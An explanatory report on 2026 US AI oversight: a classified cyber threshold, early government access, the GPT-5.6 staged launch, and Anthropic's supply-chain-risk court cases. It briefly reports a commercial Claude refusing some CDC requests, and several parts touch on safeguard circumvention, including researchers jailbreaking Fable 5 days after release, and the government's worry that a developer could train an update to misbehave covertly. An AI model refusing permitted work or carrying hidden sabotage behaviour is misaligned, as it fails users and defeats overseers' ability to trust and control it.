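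#### The classified threshold

Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a separate body from CAISI) to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

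The tests measure only hacking and related skills, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

Because the tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, a developer cannot reliably determine whether its model is above the threshold without asking officials. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold as a published number of computing operations, which a developer could compare with its own training records. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not entitle anyone to see them.

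The NSA can decide that a model is covered without the developer's agreement, and in that sense Breaking Defense (2026) was right to argue that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system. But section 3(a) does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and the order attaches no duty or penalty to the label of covered model. If a developer did not hand over its model, the NSA could presumably test it after it went on sale, as any customer could.

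#### Early access and trusted partners

Under Section 3(b), a developer in the voluntary framework can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and limits on how officials use the model. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

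Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long only those partners may have it. If a developer gives the government access on 1 September and trusted partners access on 1 October, the public might get the model a week later or in the new year, and both would fit the text. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote of access "up to 30 days before broader release".

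The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how an organisation can become one. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate passage directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Under the order, developers and the government will "collaborate" to select partners, but it does not specify who decides if they disagree, a question that arose in practice with GPT-5.6.

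#### The clause against licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause prevents officials from relying on section 3 to impose such a requirement, but it does not forbid them to use a power they already have under another law. A White House official later overstated the clause's effect by telling Axios that the order bars such requirements.

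Section 5(a) of the order preserves any authority the law grants to a department, including Commerce's power over exports. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. So the 12 June letter to Anthropic did not breach the order, although it was hard to reconcile with the order's tone. Anthropic also could not have sued on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

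*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the clause ends the idea of an FDA for AI, but that the same section builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system. The classified tests are the most important part because Congress would need a way to decide which models are dangerous if it wanted to require approval for them, and the NSA would already have one. Congress would still have to add the duty to apply, the grounds for refusal and the penalties.

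### GOLD EAGLE

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, or by 2 July according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The Treasury hosts it with support from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

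If a hundred companies scan the same open-source program with similar models, its volunteer maintainers may receive a hundred reports of the same flaw. To deal with this problem, the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the patches. The White House (2026) said that it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. The announcement does not name the participating companies or say how many flaws they have fixed.

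Participation is voluntary, and companies have reason to hesitate because telling others about a security flaw can expose them to lawsuits. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records about the programme, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed a bill to extend them to 11 December. The administration seems to agree that they are necessary, since a senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

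GOLD EAGLE has no power over model releases, but it gives early access a practical use. A delay helps defenders only if they find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model, and a clearinghouse that works well could make a short delay more useful.

### What CAISI could already test

The government had already arranged access to unreleased models before Executive Order 14409. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026, four weeks before the order, giving CAISI testing agreements with five major American developers.

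The May agreements cover joint research and the evaluation of models before and after release. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past its filters, which would be hard to measure through an ordinary customer account.

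Executive Order 14409 added the classified threshold, the NSA's leading role and government involvement in choosing the first users. It gave CAISI no role by name. The other departments must consult Commerce, through the standards agency that houses CAISI, but Commerce has no other role. CAISI still did the testing for GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cited a Financial Times report that suggested both CAISI and the NSA would be central to setting and monitoring the standards.

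Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier had proposed a simpler system in May. Under their plan, as the James Madison Institute describes it, developers would agree to share any model that has materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and respond through existing channels, without a new law. The institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, preferred this plan because it expects a later administration to use any official choke point as a political tool.

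The proposal would end officials' role in choosing customers, the part of the current system that most resembles licensing. But it would not prevent every emergency. Government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around its safeguards within days.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to the government in late May, about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect officials to approve individual customers.

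On 24 June, Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The same day, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the first release would go only to a small group. According to a person cited by The Information, he said complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

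The source told Axios that the reason for the request was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level in the company's risk framework.

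#### Who chose the first customers

The limited preview began with about 20 companies on Friday 26 June, the day OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Accounts differ on how the companies were chosen. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved them. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

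The memo is better evidence than the announcement because Altman was explaining to his own staff how the launch would work, while OpenAI wrote the announcement when it still needed officials' goodwill for a wider release. Officials may have only looked over a list and raised no objections, which Altman loosely described as approval. Even so, OpenAI evidently did not feel free to add customers without telling the government first.

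#### From 20 companies to everyone

OpenAI said on 26 June that officials knew about its plan for a broad launch and supported it, provided no concerns arose during additional testing. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that the models would launch publicly that Thursday. On 8 July, Axios cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

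The White House disputed that description. An official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any tests and meetings are voluntary.

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

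It is hard to tell what those changes were. Nextgov asked OpenAI whether it had altered the models themselves, but received no reply before publishing *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the launch, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That comparison leaves out the version that the first 20 companies used, so it does not measure the effect of the government's review. At least some of the safety work came earlier. The July report mentions 700,000 hours of chip time for automated attacks on OpenAI's own safeguards, which the company had already reported in its June announcement.

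The sequence closely followed section 3(b). The government had access for about a month, then selected partners did, then the public. But officials had not finished the framework. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had not released the procedures, standards or definitions that would apply. OpenAI had no published test to pass, and officials had no deadline to finish.

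### The finished framework

Officials finished the framework in early August but kept the text private. Apart from the exclusion of open models, outsiders have to infer most of its terms from the order.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare on 13 October, lists unanswered questions that matter to anyone planning a release, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments. Allied governments that want to test American models themselves would need to know the answer to the last question, as would a developer that had already promised them access.

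Protect Democracy alleges that the government repeats the review for each new frontier model. It alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for a claim they believe but cannot yet prove, and it does not name a model released after GPT-5.6. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic, at least, committed to future reviews when it negotiated the end of the June export controls.

### Is this licensing in practice?

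A licensing system normally has a rule that forbids an activity without permission, an official who can grant permission, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The United States regulates medicines this way. A company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law even if the drug turns out to be safe.

No legal rule barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and it would have faced no legal penalty for doing so. The claim that the government has created a "de facto" licensing system therefore means that developers now wait for officials' approval as if the law required it.

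Adam Conner makes the fullest case for this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that might refuse. Conner also wrote the Lawfare article, so the two pieces reflect one author's view.

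The evidence from GPT-5.6 is strongest for the claim about early access, because of Altman's memo. The evidence on timing is weaker but still substantial. OpenAI delayed its public launch at the government's request, made its plans conditional on further tests and announced a date after them. There is much less evidence on standards, since neither side has said what the model had to achieve. Altman's "many changes" could mean that officials set requirements, or that they pointed out weaknesses that OpenAI wanted to fix anyway.

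Writing after the order to Anthropic but before GPT-5.6, Transformer called the system the worst kind of licensing regime because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. That criticism applies only partly to the OpenAI case. Officials raised their concerns before the public launch, so ordinary customers did not lose a product they already relied on, but there was still no published threshold.

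Conner's most alarming examples are hypothetical. He suggests that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He offers no evidence that either has happened. The examples show why officials need published criteria for choosing trusted partners, but they are little help in judging how officials have chosen them so far.

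#### The administration's reply

The administration has given two answers, one about law and one about security. The legal answer is that companies make their own decisions and need no permission. That is correct as far as Executive Order 14409 goes. Fortune reported that OpenAI has also called its participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" in a statement to the New York Times quoted by IAPP.

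There is a strong security case for early access. If testers find a problem after launch, a provider can switch off a closed model, but it cannot take back an attack method that someone has obtained from it. Testing before release avoids that risk, and giving defenders the model first may let them repair flaws before attackers find them. Axios' source said officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful.

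OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning but thinks it also counts against long restrictions. Its system card says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but that this advantage for defenders may shrink as models improve. Most defenders were not among the first 20 companies. While the model was restricted, small hospital networks and open-source projects could benefit from it only if a larger partner scanned their software. The security argument therefore best supports a short delay with a large and varied group of partners.

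It also does not settle whether the system is voluntary. Good reasons for early access would justify a mandatory system at least as well.

### What it would cost to refuse

A developer that is legally free to refuse can still have good reason to think refusing would be a mistake. The table compares the arrangements that existed by the summer of 2026.

| Arrangement | What officials obtain | May the developer lawfully refuse? | Pressure behind it |
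|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Tests before and after release | Yes, a company need not sign one | Little that is visible |
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners | Yes | Possible use of export controls or other powers |
| GPT-5.6 request | A launch limited to about 20 companies | Yes | The same, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls |
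| Anthropic's June commitments | Early access to future models | Probably, since no direct fine applies | Commerce can bring back the licence requirement |
| 12 June letter to Anthropic | An end to unlicensed foreign access | No | Criminal and civil penalties |

A developer that refuses mainly risks receiving an "is-informed" letter on the evening of the launch. It might eventually win the argument that API access is not an export, but its customers could move to a competitor in the meantime. Kessler made this risk explicit in July, after OpenAI had already agreed, by saying that BIS has tools to use against companies outside the voluntary route.

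When OpenAI had to decide on 24 June, Anthropic's two models had been offline for 12 days and nobody outside the negotiations knew when they would return. Altman told staff he hoped the delay would last a couple of weeks, which was clearly better than a suspension with no end date. Accepting a delay would have made sense even if OpenAI thought a letter was unlikely.

A developer can more easily refuse to delay a release if it has already checked its users' citizenship and location, which Anthropic had not done. Officials would then have less to threaten it with, because an export order would not shut down its domestic service. The order would still deprive it of foreign sales and perhaps the work of many of its engineers. A company that sells worldwide would probably prefer a short delay to those losses.

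Refusing could also damage a developer's wider relationship with the government, which buys AI and can help or hinder a company in many other ways. A developer may also want to agree. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and a company that helps design such a process can try to make it faster and more predictable. The early previews of GPT-5.6 came before Anthropic's letter, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain them. That fear might explain why OpenAI later accepted approval of individual customers, which it had not expected.

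### What would show coercion

The clearest evidence would be a message in which an official linked OpenAI's answer to the threat of an export letter, a lost contract or an investigation. Sworn testimony from Altman or Lutnick about their conversation on 24 June could also establish that link. A draft letter to OpenAI in Commerce's files would show that officials were ready to compel the company, but not that OpenAI knew this when it agreed.

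Public statements are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's decision was voluntary. OpenAI had an interest in calling it voluntary while it waited for a wider launch. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on social media, which shows that he disliked the outcome, but people often reluctantly agree to requests they could safely refuse.

The administration's security explanation would be more convincing if records showed that officials asked only for stronger protection against cyberattacks, and much less convincing if they showed that officials asked OpenAI to change the model's political answers or favour certain customers. Officials left GPT-5.5 on sale even though Anthropic found that it could do what Amazon's report described. This suggests that they were not applying one standard to every model, though they may have worried about abilities that the report did not cover.

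The most useful test of whether companies really decide would be an open refusal before launch. If a developer turned down a request, released its model on schedule and kept its foreign customers, the administration could cite the case as proof that the choice belongs to companies. If officials sent the developer a letter a few days later, they would have to explain why its model was more dangerous than those whose developers had agreed to wait. Anthropic's refusal in June comes close, and export controls followed within hours. But Fable was already public and officials had a particular jailbreak in mind, so the controls are consistent with either an emergency response or a punishment for refusing.

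## Using government purchasing power against a developer

A government can also press a developer by refusing to buy from it. Officials need much less legal authority for this than for an order about who may use a model. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may generally choose whom it deals with, and an agency that dislikes a developer's terms can let the contract expire.

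The pressure is greater when the government also tells its contractors to stop using the product. An engineering firm might use a model for both Pentagon projects and commercial work. If the Pentagon bans the model from its projects, the firm may drop it everywhere to avoid running two sets of tools. The developer then loses the firm's commercial business too, even though the firm had no complaint about the model.

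The Defense Department did both to Anthropic in early 2026, more than three months before the Commerce Department's export order. Two courts have since reviewed the Defense Department's actions and reached opposite results.

### The two supply-chain statutes

Officials who want to bar a company from federal contracts normally use suspension or debarment, which have set procedures for notice and reply. Congress has also created special powers to use against suppliers who might sabotage the government's computer systems. Just Security describes one of these powers, section 3252 of title 10, as a "tailored national security authority" for protecting the most sensitive military systems.

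Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attack through its suppliers, as Judge Rita Lin explained in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The section covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It addresses the risk that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert such a system, for example by planting a harmful function in it.

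Before excluding a supplier, the Defense Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The section does not require advance notice to the supplier. Lin presumed that Congress omitted this requirement because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no constitutional right to notice.

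Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader, because any agency head can use it and it covers information technology in general, including cloud services. Its definition of risk includes manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it, and applies to "any person", not just an adversary. The supplier normally gets 30 days to respond before the agency decides. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

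| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Defense Secretary and a few other defence officials | The head of any executive agency |
| **Risk** | An adversary subverts a national security system | Any person sabotages or manipulates information technology |
| **Findings** | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, after a joint recommendation by the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
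| **Notice to the supplier** | None required in advance | 30 days to respond, or a later chance in urgent cases |
| **Reach** | Supplies for national security systems, including through subcontractors | The agency's own technology purchases, including through subcontractors |
| **Court** | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

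The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law under which courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. A supplier excluded under section 4713 must instead challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts when the department used both statutes.

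Under either statute, the Defense Secretary can control what the department buys and what its contractors supply to it. The Secretary cannot use either statute to ban a supplier from selling to the rest of the government, or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier.

### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

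Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

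In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in three months of e-mails with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The e-mails were polite, but both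 sides also made their case in the press. Amodei published a long essay and gave an interview to the New York Times on the subject.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

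These threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous for military systems, while an order under the Defense Production Act would treat it as too important to lose. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling the company by that Friday.

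### What Trump and Hegseth announced

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

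The following Monday, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to contractors in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither post cited any legal authority. Michael wrote a four-page memo that day justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March.

| Date | Form | What it ordered | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's post | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | None cited |
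| 27 February | Hegseth's post | The department designates Anthropic, and military contractors end all business with it | None cited, and none for the ban on contractors' other business |
| 3 March, received 4 March | Letter from Hegseth | Anthropic may not supply national security systems | Section 3252 |
| 3 March, received 19 March | Formal determination, after a notice received on 4 March | The department excludes Anthropic from its technology purchases | Section 4713 |

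The figure for the delay in the last row comes from Anthropic's brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), which lists the date on each document and the date it arrived. Anthropic had already been in court for ten days when it received the section 4713 determination.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he e-mailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day the department's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

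The posts went furthest beyond the statutes in their demands on contractors. Under Hegseth's wording, an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to answer customers' questions would have had to stop or risk its military work. Justice Department lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. They also narrowed the section 3252 designation to cases where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors could keep using Claude for other federal or commercial work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

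By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the announcements. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defence.

#### Whether a post can be an order

Federal agencies treated Trump's post as binding. The personnel office blocked Claude, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its government AI service, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything "per POTUS".

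The government argued in court that Hegseth's sentence about contractors had no legal effect and that he could not have meant it literally, because he had no authority to order such a ban. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth heads the department, his wording was unqualified, and officials could enforce the ban by quietly giving no more contracts to companies that ignored it. She also reasoned that the government's theory would protect the worst cases from review, since an official could defend any unlawful order by saying he had no authority to issue it.

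Lin thought it was a close question whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was also a final decision. She did not have to decide, because she also found the formal designation unlawful. Trump was not a defendant, so she barred agencies from carrying out his post. A company named in such a post can therefore probably challenge it before receiving any formal document, if the official claims to have made a decision and others are already following it.

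Trump and Hegseth mostly addressed agencies and contractors, but they also made demands of Anthropic. Hegseth wrote that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Neither identified a law that would let him compel this.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March over the posts and the section 3252 designation. Lin temporarily blocked all of them on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She called the government's record "slim". All of its reasoning was in Michael's memo, which he wrote after both posts.

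Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both posts contained the complaint that it had tried to "strong-arm" the military. She took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful. The memo supported her reading, because Michael wrote in it that the risk had grown as a result of Anthropic using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

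The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. But the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic high security clearances. The first mention of a supply-chain risk in the record came after the dispute became public. Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

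Anthropic also won on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The department had labelled it a security risk without giving it a chance to respond, and had shown no emergency that would excuse this. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that Hesai should have received notice and the unclassified evidence before the department listed it as a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no principled reason to give an American contractor less protection.

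She found several violations of section 3252 itself:

- Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk, because the section is aimed at covert sabotage and the company had stated its position openly.
- Hegseth asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any, and his letters to Congress left out the required explanation.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. He was also the department's negotiator with Anthropic.

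Anthropic lost its claim that the president has no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin held that the company had not shown this, since it had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Her ruling blocks the ban because of its motive and the lack of procedure, so a later president who gave neutral reasons and followed a fair process might be able to impose a similar one.

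Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and ordered a permanent injunction. She did not require any agency to buy Claude, and the Defense Department could still lawfully end its contracts.

### The appeals court's ruling

In Anthropic's separate challenge to the section 4713 designation, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They agreed to hear the case quickly. In June the department told Anthropic the result of its reconsideration, and the court later added a second petition from the company to the case.

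Former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Only one brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the department had sufficient grounds to find that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the statute (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the phrase "ample support" from the ruling. Katsas concluded that balancing the risks of new technology is the Secretary's job and that Hegseth had stayed within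 his statutory and constitutional authority.

The majority also gave a different explanation for the department's designation, attributing it to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms and not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Constitution strongly protects a company's public criticism, but refusing a customer's terms is ordinarily a business decision, and the customer can respond by buying from another company.

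Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, so the department could not use this power against it. The Clearinghouse's summary omits the word "not" when describing her view, evidently by mistake. Henderson had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

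On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) supports the request in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* because the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. That objection is reasonable, but the words "any person" make section 4713 harder to confine to foreign enemies than section 3252.

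Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court had not yet announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are a small sample. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

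### Whether a supplier that can change its model is a risk

The government's argument has changed since March. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Michael had dropped the claim from his sworn statements by 24 March, and the government offered Lin no evidence for it.

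The government then relied on the risk that a developer could train an updated version of the model to behave badly in certain situations. The department might install the update without noticing the problem, because nobody can fully predict a model's behavior by inspecting it. Katsas made this point at the May hearing, telling the lawyers to forget about a "kill switch in real time" because the department would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

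The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it needed a reason to distrust this company in particular. In the appeals court, its lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of an "increasingly hostile posture" and possible new red lines. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders who depend on it.

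Michael gave an example that supports this concern. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. A commander has good reason to avoid a tool that might require a phone call to the supplier during a battle. The government's other examples are weaker. In one, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the department that the company did not object. In another, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

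These are all reasons to doubt that Anthropic will agree to every use, but they are poor evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model. A company planning sabotage would have had reason to sign the contract and keep its access. Anthropic instead refused openly and offered to help with its own replacement. The department also tests each new version with its cloud providers and decides when to install it. The government did not show that these tests were inadequate, though no test could rule out a hidden flaw.

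A buyer is still entitled to trust one supplier less than another, and judges are poorly equipped to second-guess the military on this. That is the best argument for the appeals court's deference, but it is a better justification for ending the contract than for the label, because a department that does not trust Anthropic's next model can decline to install it.

The government answered that ending its own contracts would not be enough, because Claude also reaches the department through other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. Her reply may be incomplete, because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude. But the department could have written a ban on Claude into the contracts that worried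 it, without declaring the company a risk to national security.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different statutes. The government made that point to the D.C. Circuit after losing in California, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit also has no authority over Lin's court, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The government's appeal of her March injunction was on hold there in August because both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

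Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary", a strange description of a contractor that had passed the department's own vetting. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition that covers any person who might manipulate a product. A court could reasonably find that Anthropic met only the broader definition.

The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day and in the same dispute. They may differ because Lin also had to judge the posts. A refusal to accept contract terms could explain why the department stopped buying Claude, especially after Hegseth made "any lawful use" a general requirement in January. But it cannot explain why he tried to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its commercial business, or why Trump ordered civilian agencies to drop Claude. The evidence of retaliation is strongest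 for those measures, which the D.C. Circuit did not review.

For now, the Defense Department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and so can contractors in their other business, though some contractors may decide not to. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the designation requires and would give the department some of the effect of the boycott that Lin struck down.

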